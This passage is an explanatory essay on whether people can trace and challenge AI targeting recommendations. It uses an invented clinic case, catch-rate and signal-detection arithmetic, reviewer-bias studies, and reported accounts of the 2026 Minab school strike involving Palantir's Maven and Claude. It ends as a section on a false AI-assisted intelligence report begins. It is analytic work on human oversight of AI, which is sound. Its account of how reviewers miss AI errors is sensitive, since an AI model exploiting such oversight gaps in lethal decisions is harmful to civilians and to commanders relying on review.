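# Can people challenge AI recommendations in military decisions? Traceability and the catching of errors

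## What it means to trace and challenge an AI recommendation

Armed forces use AI software that recommends targets, assesses threats and drafts intelligence reports. Such software is usually called a decision-support system, which analyses data and offers a recommendation but leaves the decision to a person. A recommendation here is any output that someone can accept or reject, such as a proposed target, a label on a map or a written assessment. Defenders of these systems often say that people stay in control because someone can trace a recommendation back to its grounds and refuse it. This claim is partly about the software and partly about people, who have to notice when the software is wrong and be in a position to act.

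In an invented case, a decision-support system at a headquarters analyses the night's satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and a database of known military sites during an air campaign. By six in the morning it has ranked sixty proposed targets. The ninth is a two-storey building on the edge of a town. The screen shows the label "probable command post", a confidence of 87 percent and a low estimate of civilian harm. The label is wrong because the army unit that used the building left four years ago and a clinic moved in. The database entry is six years old, and the vehicles in the yard are ambulances and delivery vans.

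Three people see the recommendation in turn. An intelligence analyst checks whether the system has identified the building correctly. A military lawyer considers whether it is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A commander decides whether to authorise the strike. Each is a reviewer, a person who must accept, reject or question a recommendation before anyone acts on it.

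*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses a similar set-up as an illustration. The system gives analysts a ranked target list with confidence levels, sourcing and estimated collateral damage for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risks.

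### What the system does, and how it differs from an autonomous weapon

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, note that militaries could use decision support software at almost any stage of targeting, including designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, found tools on offer for mapping enemy forces, matching weapons to artillery targets, generating whole courses of action and forecasting political instability.

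Computerised decision aids have existed for decades. The older ones follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and tracing has become a distinct problem because the route from input to output is often hard to follow.

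The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." Such a weapon flying over the town might select the clinic and strike it without anyone having considered that building. By contrast, the headquarters software can only put the clinic on a list, and three people then have to approve it as a target.

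Those three decisions are the only safeguard, and it is easy to assume too much about them. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgment, when it may well weaken it. Before the analyst starts work this morning, the system has already selected, ordered and labelled the sixty buildings she will consider.

### Three kinds of trace

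A trace is the record that links a recommendation to its data, its processing and its stated reasons. A system has traceability if its recommendations come with a trace that people can use during or after the decision. People use the word "trace" for at least three kinds of record, and in the clinic case, having one kind does not mean having the others.

A source trace shows where the data came from, including which satellite took the image and when, who intercepted the radio traffic, and how old the database entry is. It lets the analyst see that nobody has verified the entry for six years, but not how much the entry affected the recommendation. The system may have relied on the radio traffic and barely used the database.

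A reason trace gives the grounds for the output. It may be a list of the inputs that counted most or, if the software is a language model, a written chain of reasoning. For this building, it might list a known military site, vehicles consistent with a headquarters, and radio activity nearby. Each item looks plausible, but without dates a reader cannot tell that the first is out of date. Stated reasons can also differ from what the software computed, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon require reasoning traces that are "faithful" as well as readable.

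An activity log records who did what and when. The system, running a particular software version, issued the recommendation at 05:52. The analyst opened it at 06:14 and approved it forty seconds later. The lawyer approved it at 06:31 and the commander at 06:40. An investigator would want all of this, but the log contains nothing about the building, so it would not have helped the analyst judge the recommendation at 06:14.

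Any of these can exist without the other two. A headquarters can keep perfect logs of how its staff used a piece of software even if nobody can reconstruct the software's reasoning. Who can open the trace also matters. The analyst may be able to check the age of the database entry with one click, while the commander's screen shows only a label, a percentage and two approvals.

### Four kinds of challenge

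Challenging a recommendation means questioning it in a way that can change the decision, so complaining to a colleague doesn't count. A reviewer can reject the recommendation, correct it, delay it or escalate it up the chain of command, and these actions affect the clinic quite differently.

Suppose the analyst rejects number nine. The clinic comes off the day's list, but the old database entry remains, and the next night's run may propose the clinic again to a different analyst. To prevent that, she has to correct the entry as well.

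A person can also correct a recommendation without rejecting it. Suppose the lawyer accepts the mistaken label "command post" but notices that the estimate of civilian harm leaves out a block of flats next door. He raises the estimate and leaves the building on the list. He has improved the recommendation but missed the main error.

Asking for a delay makes sense when a reviewer has a doubt but no proof. The lawyer may not know what the building is now, but because the information is six years old, he asks for a new drone pass before anyone decides. Waiting can mean losing the target, though. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's illustration, the target is preparing to move, and the officers must weigh that risk against the larger blast radius of the only munition available.

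Escalation passes the question to someone with more authority. A junior analyst who cannot remove a target herself may have no other option. Unless she can also delay the strike, it may go ahead before anyone reviews her message.

Traces and challenges are also independent. An analyst who once worked in the town might recognise the clinic and reject the recommendation without opening any trace. A lawyer might have all three traces but no way to record an objection, because the software offers only a button marked "concur". This is why meaningful human control covers more than access to information. It is the demand that people have enough understanding, time and authority over the use of force to be responsible for it.

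### Relying on the system too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe it as over-trust that reduces independent checking. They consider it particularly dangerous when software combines several analytical steps into one recommendation and the pace is fast.

The bias takes two forms. An error of commission is following wrong advice. For example, the analyst approves the clinic as a target because the system has labelled it a command post, even though she has a photograph that shows a red crescent on its roof. An error of omission is missing something that the system did not flag. Suppose the system correctly labels number twelve on the list as an ammunition store but misses the school behind it. Working by hand, the analyst would have checked the surroundings, but with the system she sees no warning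 and doesn't look. A trace is likely to help less here, because there is no warning whose grounds she could inspect.

Accepting a wrong recommendation does not by itself prove automation bias. If the system is right nineteen times in twenty and the analyst has half a minute to decide, approving the recommendation may be reasonable. The cause may instead be confirmation bias, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways list separately, if she already believed there was a command post in that part of town and would have believed it without the software.

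The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. After the mistake with the clinic, the analyst might discard the rest of the list and go back to choosing targets by hand from the same outdated database, making more mistakes than the system did. Reviewers who rejected every recommendation would never approve a strike on a clinic, but the system would be useless to them. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

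### What official texts promise

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to *AI Ethical Principles*, an announcement from the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), they cover both combat and non-combat functions. They would therefore apply to the headquarters software.

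The "traceable" principle, which Directive 3000.09 reproduces in full, calls for relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", of how developers built it and of how it operates. It also calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The principle concerns an AI capability as a whole and does not call for a record attached to each recommendation. The department could arguably satisfy it with well-documented training data and a good manual, even if the analyst had no way to learn the age of the database entry.

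NATO's principle of "explainability and traceability" is part of a set that dates from October 2021 and was revised in July 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. It calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methodologies, sources and procedures. It does not specify who should understand the applications, or whether they should understand them before or after a strike.

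The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make informed judgments and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The State Department issued the declaration in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

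Directive 3000.09 is much more detailed. It calls for technology and data that the people concerned can inspect, audit and explain, interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and realistic testing. But it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover decision-support systems such as the one at the headquarters.

The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out potential targets to their operators and rank the ones selected. It would therefore apply to software inside a weapon that drew an operator's attention to the clinic, but not to separate software that put the same clinic on a list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think decision support has escaped scrutiny because officials presume it preserves human judgment, and they want the directive to include it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies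 (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further and argues for treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

### What still stands in 2026

The Pentagon's new AI strategy neither mentions nor rescinds the 2020 principles, so they remain in place on paper. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has also called itself since September 2025, issued the strategy in January. Its passage on "Responsible AI" demands models free of ideological "tuning" and of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also orders the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it.

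The strategy also sets up a monthly board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The 2020 principles rest on a Secretary's memorandum, so the board appears able to waive them. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted the missing principles. It also reported that the strategy had not explicitly dropped a long-stated preference for "meaningful human control", but warned that commanders might now interpret the phrase differently. Directive 3000.09 uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains does not require manual control of the weapon. In March 2026 the Service still treated the 2023 directive, which refers to the principles, as current policy.

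The larger change came on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Reliability was also on the 2020 list, and controllability is a fair replacement for "governable". The memorandum has no counterpart to traceability and does not contain the word. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A headquarters that bombed the clinic, noticed the mistake and then updated its database could arguably claim to have met that definition.

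The memorandum's passage on accountability deals with censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy rather than mistaken strikes. The part closest to the Political Declaration is an order for a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations, which does not mention automation bias. Neither the memorandum nor the January strategy mentions the declaration, so neither withdraws American support for it.

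The memorandum rescinds NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance. Agencies must revise their policies to match the new memorandum, and they could still drop the 2020 principles when they do.

Directive 3000.09 is also due for replacement. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update it. In July, the law and policy journal Just Security described the update as pending. Any new text would supersede the 2023 wording and could bring decision-support systems into scope or leave them out.

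In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the department how the new directive would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations. The same month, a Senate committee approved a defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

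### From a trace to a changed decision

None of these texts guarantees that anyone will catch the mistake about the clinic. A trace can save the building only if five things happen in order.

1. The trace exists. The system has stored the age of the database entry and attached it to the recommendation.
2. The reviewer looks. The analyst opens the trace, with dozens of other targets waiting.
3. The reviewer sees the error. She takes the six-year-old date as grounds for doubting the label. (She might as easily take it as a sign that the site is well established.)
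4. The reviewer acts. She rejects, corrects, delays or escalates the recommendation instead of keeping her doubt to herself.
5. The decision changes. Her objection reaches the commander in time, and the commander takes the building off the strike list.

The steps come in series, so if any one fails, the clinic stays on the list. The analyst who happens to know the town can skip the first two, but a headquarters cannot count on having her there. The American and NATO principles on traceability mostly concern the first step, and the training in the Political Declaration might help with the second and third. For the last two, the analyst needs time, rank and a commander who will listen. The 2020 principles come closest to addressing this under "governable", which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. That would let the headquarters switch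 off the software, but would not give the analyst the authority to take one building off the list.

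## How to measure whether a reviewer catches errors

To judge whether the analyst catches errors, the headquarters needs to know, over a long run of recommendations, whether each one was right and whether she accepted it. Removing one clinic from one list would not show that review works there, because she may happen to know the town, or she may reject every third building out of caution.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
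|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Missed error | Catch |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that she rejects. Researchers often call a missed error over-reliance and a false rejection under-reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does.

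The table has no category for errors of omission, such as when a reviewer misses the school behind the ammunition store because the system did not flag it. To count them, an evaluator has to treat the absence of a flag as a recommendation too ("nothing here to worry about") and check whether it was right.

### Why approval rates and trust ratings mislead

An activity log gives the approval rate with no extra work, but to fill in the table, somebody has to find out what each building really was. There may be no follow-up check after a rejection, and a strike can destroy the evidence.

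Suppose the headquarters system issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the analyst approves 880. She may have rejected all 100 errors and 20 good targets, leaving no errors among her approvals. But if she had picked her 120 rejections at random, about 88 of the 880 approvals would be wrong, which is 10 percent, the same error share as before her review.

A low approval rate is no more informative. If she rejected half the list at random, she would look demanding, but one in ten of the targets she approved would still be wrong. Many experiments use measures with the same problem, such as how often people switch to the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these measures describe how much people rely on advice, and that judging whether they rely on it appropriately is harder.

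Asking reviewers how much they trust the system doesn't help much either. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's advice. They told the physicians the system was 96 percent accurate, then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally zero.

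Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 out of 5. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had deteriorated. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, the physicians gave the right answer 58 percent of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, that is also their catch rate, and guessing would have given 50 percent. A system that fails completely within 40 cases is unusual, and Schlicker and colleagues also mismatched sound and picture in the final block, although that should have made the failure easier to notice.

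### The catch rate as a product

The catch rate alone doesn't show where review breaks down. For a recommendation that comes with a usable trace, it can be split into three factors:

catch rate = P(look) × P(see the error, having looked) × P(act in time, having seen it)

Each P is a probability, and looking means examining the grounds for a wrong recommendation. The last factor covers both the reviewer's objection and its effect, so a doubt that reaches the commander after the strike counts as a failure. (The formula leaves out the analyst who recognises the clinic without opening anything.)

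Suppose, using invented numbers, that the analyst looks half the time, sees the error in 70 percent of the cases she looks at, and acts in time in 85 percent of the cases where she sees it. Her catch rate is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85, or about 30 percent. The headquarters could improve the trace by putting the age of the database entry in red at the top of the screen. If she then saw the error in 90 percent of the cases she looked at, her catch rate would rise to about 38 percent. Getting her to look 90 percent of the time with the old trace would raise it to about 54 percent. As long as she looks only half the time, even a perfect trace can't raise her catch rate above 50 percent.

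The comparison is slightly biased against the better trace. The analyst probably already opens the files that look odd to her, so errors in the extra files would be less obvious, and she might hurry through them. If she caught only 40 percent of the errors in those extra files, the catch rate would be about 0.43 instead of 0.54. That would still be higher than the rate with the better trace, but not by much.

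A catch rate of 30 percent is in line with a study of physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that Biro and colleagues planted errors in the messages and that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of them, for both factual errors and omissions. Drafting messages is very different from choosing targets, but the reviewers were professionals doing a familiar kind of work.

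With a 30 percent catch rate, the analyst stops 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations among the 1,000 and approves the other 70. Suppose her false rejection rate is 10 percent, so she also rejects 90 of the 900 correct ones. She then approves 880 recommendations, of which 70, or about 8 percent, are wrong, compared with 10 percent before review.

Her rejections look even worse, because 90 of the 120 are mistaken. A commander who followed them up would find that most were wrong, and might well start to overrule her. That would lower the last factor in the formula, even though the other 30 rejections had each prevented an attack on the wrong building.

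### Suspicion and discernment

An obvious remedy is to tell the analyst to be more suspicious. We can use signal detection theory to work out what this would achieve. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The signal here is a wrong recommendation.

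Each recommendation gives the analyst some impression of wrongness, stronger or weaker. Wrong recommendations give stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap, and in the standard model each forms a bell curve. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations, so it measures how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The criterion, c, is the strength of impression at which she starts to reject. Both follow from the two rates:

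d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. For the analyst, d′ is about 0.76 and c is about 0.90. The positive c means she leans towards approving.

If she becomes more suspicious, c falls and d′ stays the same. She catches more errors but also rejects more good targets. The table below compares her with a more suspicious reviewer of the same sensitivity and with one with twice her sensitivity, again over 1,000 recommendations with 100 errors.

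| | The analyst | More suspicious | More discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.51 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 59% | 59% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Recommendations approved | 880 | 671 | 851 |
| Errors among those approved | 70 (8%) | 41 (6%) | 41 (5%) |
| Mistaken rejections | 90 of 120 (75%) | 270 of 329 (82%) | 90 of 149 (60%) |

The last two reviewers would score the same on a test that counted only the errors they caught, even though one of them rejects three times as many good targets as the other.

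Some suspicion may still be justified. How much depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore treats over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. With nine correct recommendations for every wrong one, the analyst's present habits make the best use of her limited sensitivity only if a missed error is about four and a half times as bad as a lost target. Most people would consider bombing a clinic much worse than that. If a missed error is nine times as bad, she should reject whenever her impression is more typical of wrong recommendations than of right ones. She would then catch about 65 percent of the errors and reject about 35 percent of the good targets. The theory can't supply this ratio, which is a matter of moral and military judgment.

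Reviewers in experiments don't seem to discern much better than the invented analyst. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, made by dermatologists, colonoscopy specialists and lay people on tasks such as spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted them, people kept their own answer 80 percent of the time if the AI was wrong, but adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right. On average they were more stubborn than gullible, contrary to what the literature on automation bias would suggest.

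The 80 percent leaves out every case in which the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so it isn't a catch rate. If people rarely abandon an answer that matches the AI's, the averages that Berger and colleagues report imply a catch rate closer to 45 percent, a false rejection rate of about 18 percent and a d′ of roughly 0.8.

Even a proper catch rate can hide differences between kinds of error, because people may catch one kind and not another. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, and each teacher was told that the wrong mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers corrected overgenerous marks about equally well whatever the source. When the mark was too harsh, those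 who believed it came from an AI ended up 22 percent further from the fair mark than those who believed it came from a colleague. An army would likewise want separate catch rates for civilian buildings that the system labels military and military buildings that it labels civilian.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The hypothetical system is wrong one time in ten. If a better system were wrong one time in a hundred, the analyst's job would become harder in two ways.

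One of them is arithmetic. If the software makes 10 errors in 1,000 and her two rates stay the same, she catches 3 errors and wrongly rejects 99 good targets, so 97 percent of her rejections are mistaken. The headquarters is still better off because it approves 7 wrong targets instead of 70, but almost all of that improvement comes from the software.

The other is that her catch rate probably would not stay the same. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, have long known that people miss rare things more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7 percent of targets that appeared half the time and 30 percent of those that appeared one time in a hundred. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super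 Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out which part of performance changes when targets are rare. People became much less willing to say that a target was present (Hedges' g = 1.8, roughly the number of standard deviations between the two averages). Their sensitivity hardly changed (g = 0.13, which could be chance). The drop in willingness was not reliably smaller for radiologists and airport security officers than for novices.

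The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and people who review targets seldom get that feedback. Most of these tasks involve scanning a picture, which is much more like an analyst's work with satellite images than a lawyer's work with a file.

Mind wandering is another possible explanation, and it has more to do with P(look). In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, and asked them every few displays whether they had been thinking about the task. Inattention accounted for most of the rarity effect in most of the analyses, though Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably has some direct effect too. If they are right, the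 log could record that the analyst had the trace open on her screen even though she wasn't paying attention to it.

Extra reviewers add less protection when they don't work independently, and the three at the headquarters don't. The lawyer and the commander see the same label and the same stale database entry as the analyst, and each knows that someone else has checked or will check. If the three did work independently, each caught 30 percent of errors, and any one of them could stop a strike, together they would catch 66 percent of errors and wrongly reject 27 percent of the good targets.

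*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling judgments can increase errors when everyone tends to make the same kind of mistake. Students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When one cell in ten was cancerous, they missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A headquarters where any reviewer can object would catch more errors than one that took a vote, but it would still miss more of them if their rarity made all the reviewers less inclined to object.

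### Is the pair better than either alone?

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. A person working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The physicians in their study failed the first standard while the AI was good, scoring 81 percent with advice that was 90 percent correct. They failed the second after the AI deteriorated.

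*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in an analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Accepting or rejecting a target is a decision between fixed options, and for such decisions the second figure was −0.27.

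The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent and the two together with 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. If so, review is least reliable where the software outperforms its reviewers, and armies have most reason to buy software in those cases.

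Their update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, with almost entirely different studies from the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by a similar margin (g = 0.53). They again did worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI, and this loss was, if anything, larger than before (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the human checks on their work were small.

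Neither analysis measures catch rates. An accuracy score usually counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who stopped a few disastrous strikes but also caused many targets to be lost could lower the score and still be worth having. The results also vary enormously between experiments, and they come from tasks that researchers chose to study, so they cannot predict how a particular headquarters would do. To find out, the headquarters would have to measure the software alone, the staff alone and the two together. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 update tested the AI alone.

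## What a trace shows the reviewer and what it leaves out

The analyst can spot an error in a trace only if the trace contains something that would look different if the recommendation were right. The phrase "known military site" doesn't help her judge the clinic's recommendation. Almost every building on the list comes from the database of military sites, so the phrase appears in the traces of both right and wrong recommendations.

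The age of the database entry is more useful. Suppose half of the wrong recommendations rest on entries more than five years old, but only a tenth of the right ones do. If one recommendation in ten is wrong overall, then among those with old entries the share is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 36 percent.

Old entries are five times as common among the wrong recommendations as among the right ones, a figure statisticians call a likelihood ratio. For "known military site" the ratio is close to 1, so the phrase should barely change the analyst's estimate. A long trace full of such phrases would take her time to read without helping her decide which buildings to doubt.

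| Part of the trace | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source data and dates | Old information, an image of the wrong place | A recent entry that was always wrong, information that never reached the system |
| Processing steps | One source counted twice, a step that nobody checked | Mistakes already present in the data |
| Confidence score | Cases that are ambiguous to the model | Confident mistakes |
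| Stated reasons | Contradictions, false statements of fact | Influences that the model did not write down |
| Citations | Invented sources, claims that the source does not support | Mistakes in the source itself |

### Source data and its date

A source trace lists only the information that reached the system. If another agency had a photograph of the clinic's sign that never reached the system, the analyst could not tell from the trace that it was missing.

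Dates can mislead too. The clinic's entry might carry yesterday's date because a clerk changed the format of its coordinates. The analyst needs to know when somebody last checked what the building was, and a database may not store that date.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave higher figures.

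Public evidence establishes some of what happened. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016, and that the school had acquired three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. A video that the newspaper verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, which had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

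How the school came to be a target is much less certain, because almost everything published about it comes from unnamed officials. People who had heard the preliminary findings of the military's investigation told the Times that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had worked out the coordinates from outdated data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had coded the school building as a military target. Other sources gave somewhat different accounts to the Washington Post, whose report also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). One said that the military had identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the missile had missed the depot or the school had been mistaken for it in the intelligence.

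According to the same report, each site in the DIA's target database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. For the school, that agency was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff, but the person who explained the system did not know which. The Times adds that intelligence officers are supposed to verify old entries with fresh imagery. Investigators had not yet worked out why nobody did this for the school.

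An analyst had flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to the official target database, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual input. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it carried out "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

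A reviewer who traced the recommendation to its source would have found an official record from the responsible agency, and the building's label would have matched it. She would not have seen the 2019 note, because no link led to it. Her only good clue would have been the age of the data.

Commanders may have had that clue. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites earlier CNN reporting that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. If this is right, the records did reveal a weakness in the data. But if a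 warning covered hundreds of old entries, it would have given nobody a particular reason to look at the school.

### What the AI contributed in Minab

The software is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine intelligence from many sources and help commanders plan strikes. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested and ranked targets for the campaign. But in the same article, a former senior defence official cautioned against concluding that Maven had picked out the school, since the United States had been drawing up Iranian target lists for decades.

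Early accounts mostly cleared the technology of blame. Officials told the Times that the cause was probably an ordinary human error. A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported much the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and others familiar with the campaign.

In September, a Bloomberg investigation gave Maven a bigger part. As Torpey summarises it, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said that the site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some users at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. (It has since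 added checks of this kind.)

These accounts may all be true. People could have let the entry go out of date, and Maven could then have processed it as designed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed. But a user who thinks the software checks for stale records will take a recommendation as evidence that the record is current, even though nobody has checked it.

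Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Maven incorporated. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab entry.

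The Pentagon's investigation should be able to answer such questions. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version in April, and the command has kept it since. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November elections.

This kind of error is older than AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the Times, the CIA had relied on outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Those planners could also have traced the target to an official source.

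### Processing steps

Before raw data reaches an analyst's screen, software may translate a message, match a vehicle to a type, merge two reports and summarise the result. A record of these steps can show her that several pieces of evidence come from the same raw data.

Suppose the reviewer initially thinks the building is as likely to be a command post as not. A database entry, an image label and a note on the radio traffic all point to a command post, and each is four times as likely to appear if the building is one as if it isn't. If the three inputs are independent, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent. But if "command post" in the label and the note was copied from the database, the screen would show the same three reasons even though she has only one piece of evidence. The odds would then be 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

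Such a record can also show which steps used AI and whether a person checked what it did. It can't show that a step was done well, since the note "translated from Persian" is as accurate for a bad translation as for a good one. It also protects only the people who receive it, which seems to have been the problem with an intelligence report about a Chinese ship.

### The false report on a Chinese ship

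In spring 2026, during the Iran war, a false report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment, so the details below are not officially confirmed.

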